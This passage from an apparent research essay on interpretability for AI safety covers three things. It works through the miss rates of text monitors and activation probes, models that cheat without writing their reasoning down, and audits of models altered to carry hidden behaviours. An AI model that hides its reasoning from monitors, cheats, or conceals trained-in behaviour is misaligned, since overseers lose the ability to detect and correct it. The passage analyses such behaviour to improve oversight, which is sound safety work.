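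A hypothetical example shows why that condition matters. If a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous episodes and a probe misses 50%, the two together miss 10% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when the probe catches only episodes that the text monitor would have caught anyway. If models then write less down and the text monitor misses 60%, the pair misses 30%, assuming independent failures. The probe is now more valuable, because it lowers the miss rate by 30 percentage points instead of 10, but the pair misses three times as many dangerous episodes as before. If models wrote nothing down, the probe would be working alone and would miss half.

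Failures may also be more closely related than this assumes. A probe trained on examples of models writing openly about cheating may fail on models that cheat without writing about it. Henry says he would first test whether a concept keeps the same direction when the prompt or task changes. He points to one failure from 2021, when a BERT neuron appeared to track a single idea until researchers tried it on other data.

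Outsiders cannot probe a closed model. Henry's partial solution is to run a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and probe that instead. But like the frozen copy in Goodfire's experiment, the smaller model may contain no trace of what the larger one is going to do.

As a more direct remedy, Charbel-Raphaël had recommended that developers avoid designs that reason in activations instead of text. In early 2025 he still thought this was good advice. Astra suggests that competition makes that advice hard to follow.

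### Odds, markets and a better test

Few people have put numbers on their forecasts. The closest a leading researcher has come to giving a probability is Nanda's change of mind by July 2025, which Wiblin summarises as moving from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". This need not mean that Nanda expects less benefit on average. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 40% chance of a benefit worth 5 both average 2. The newer view is easier to test, because medium-sized benefits should already be appearing. Those that have appeared so far are mostly probes, which need little compute.

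Amodei still counts on interpretability, but not on it alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists several things that determine whether people lose control of a model. They include how well people can look inside it, how carefully it is trained, and whether its developers are willing, or legally required, to hold it back.

Forecasting markets add little. The one linked to Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay gave it a 45% chance of ranking among LessWrong's top fifty posts of the year, which measures what readers thought of the essay. A useful market on the 2027 goal would need a question that someone could settle. One possible question is whether auditors who have a model's internals but not its training data will identify the hidden behaviour in more than half of a set of altered models, and do so more often than auditors limited to prompting.

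Even *AuditBench*, with 56 models, is a bit small for that. If auditors succeeded on 34 of them (61%), the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could still be below half. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the models share only 14 behaviours. About 200 models with mostly different behaviours would cut the margin to 7 points, which is enough to distinguish 61% from 50%, and AI agents could run the audits by the end of 2027.
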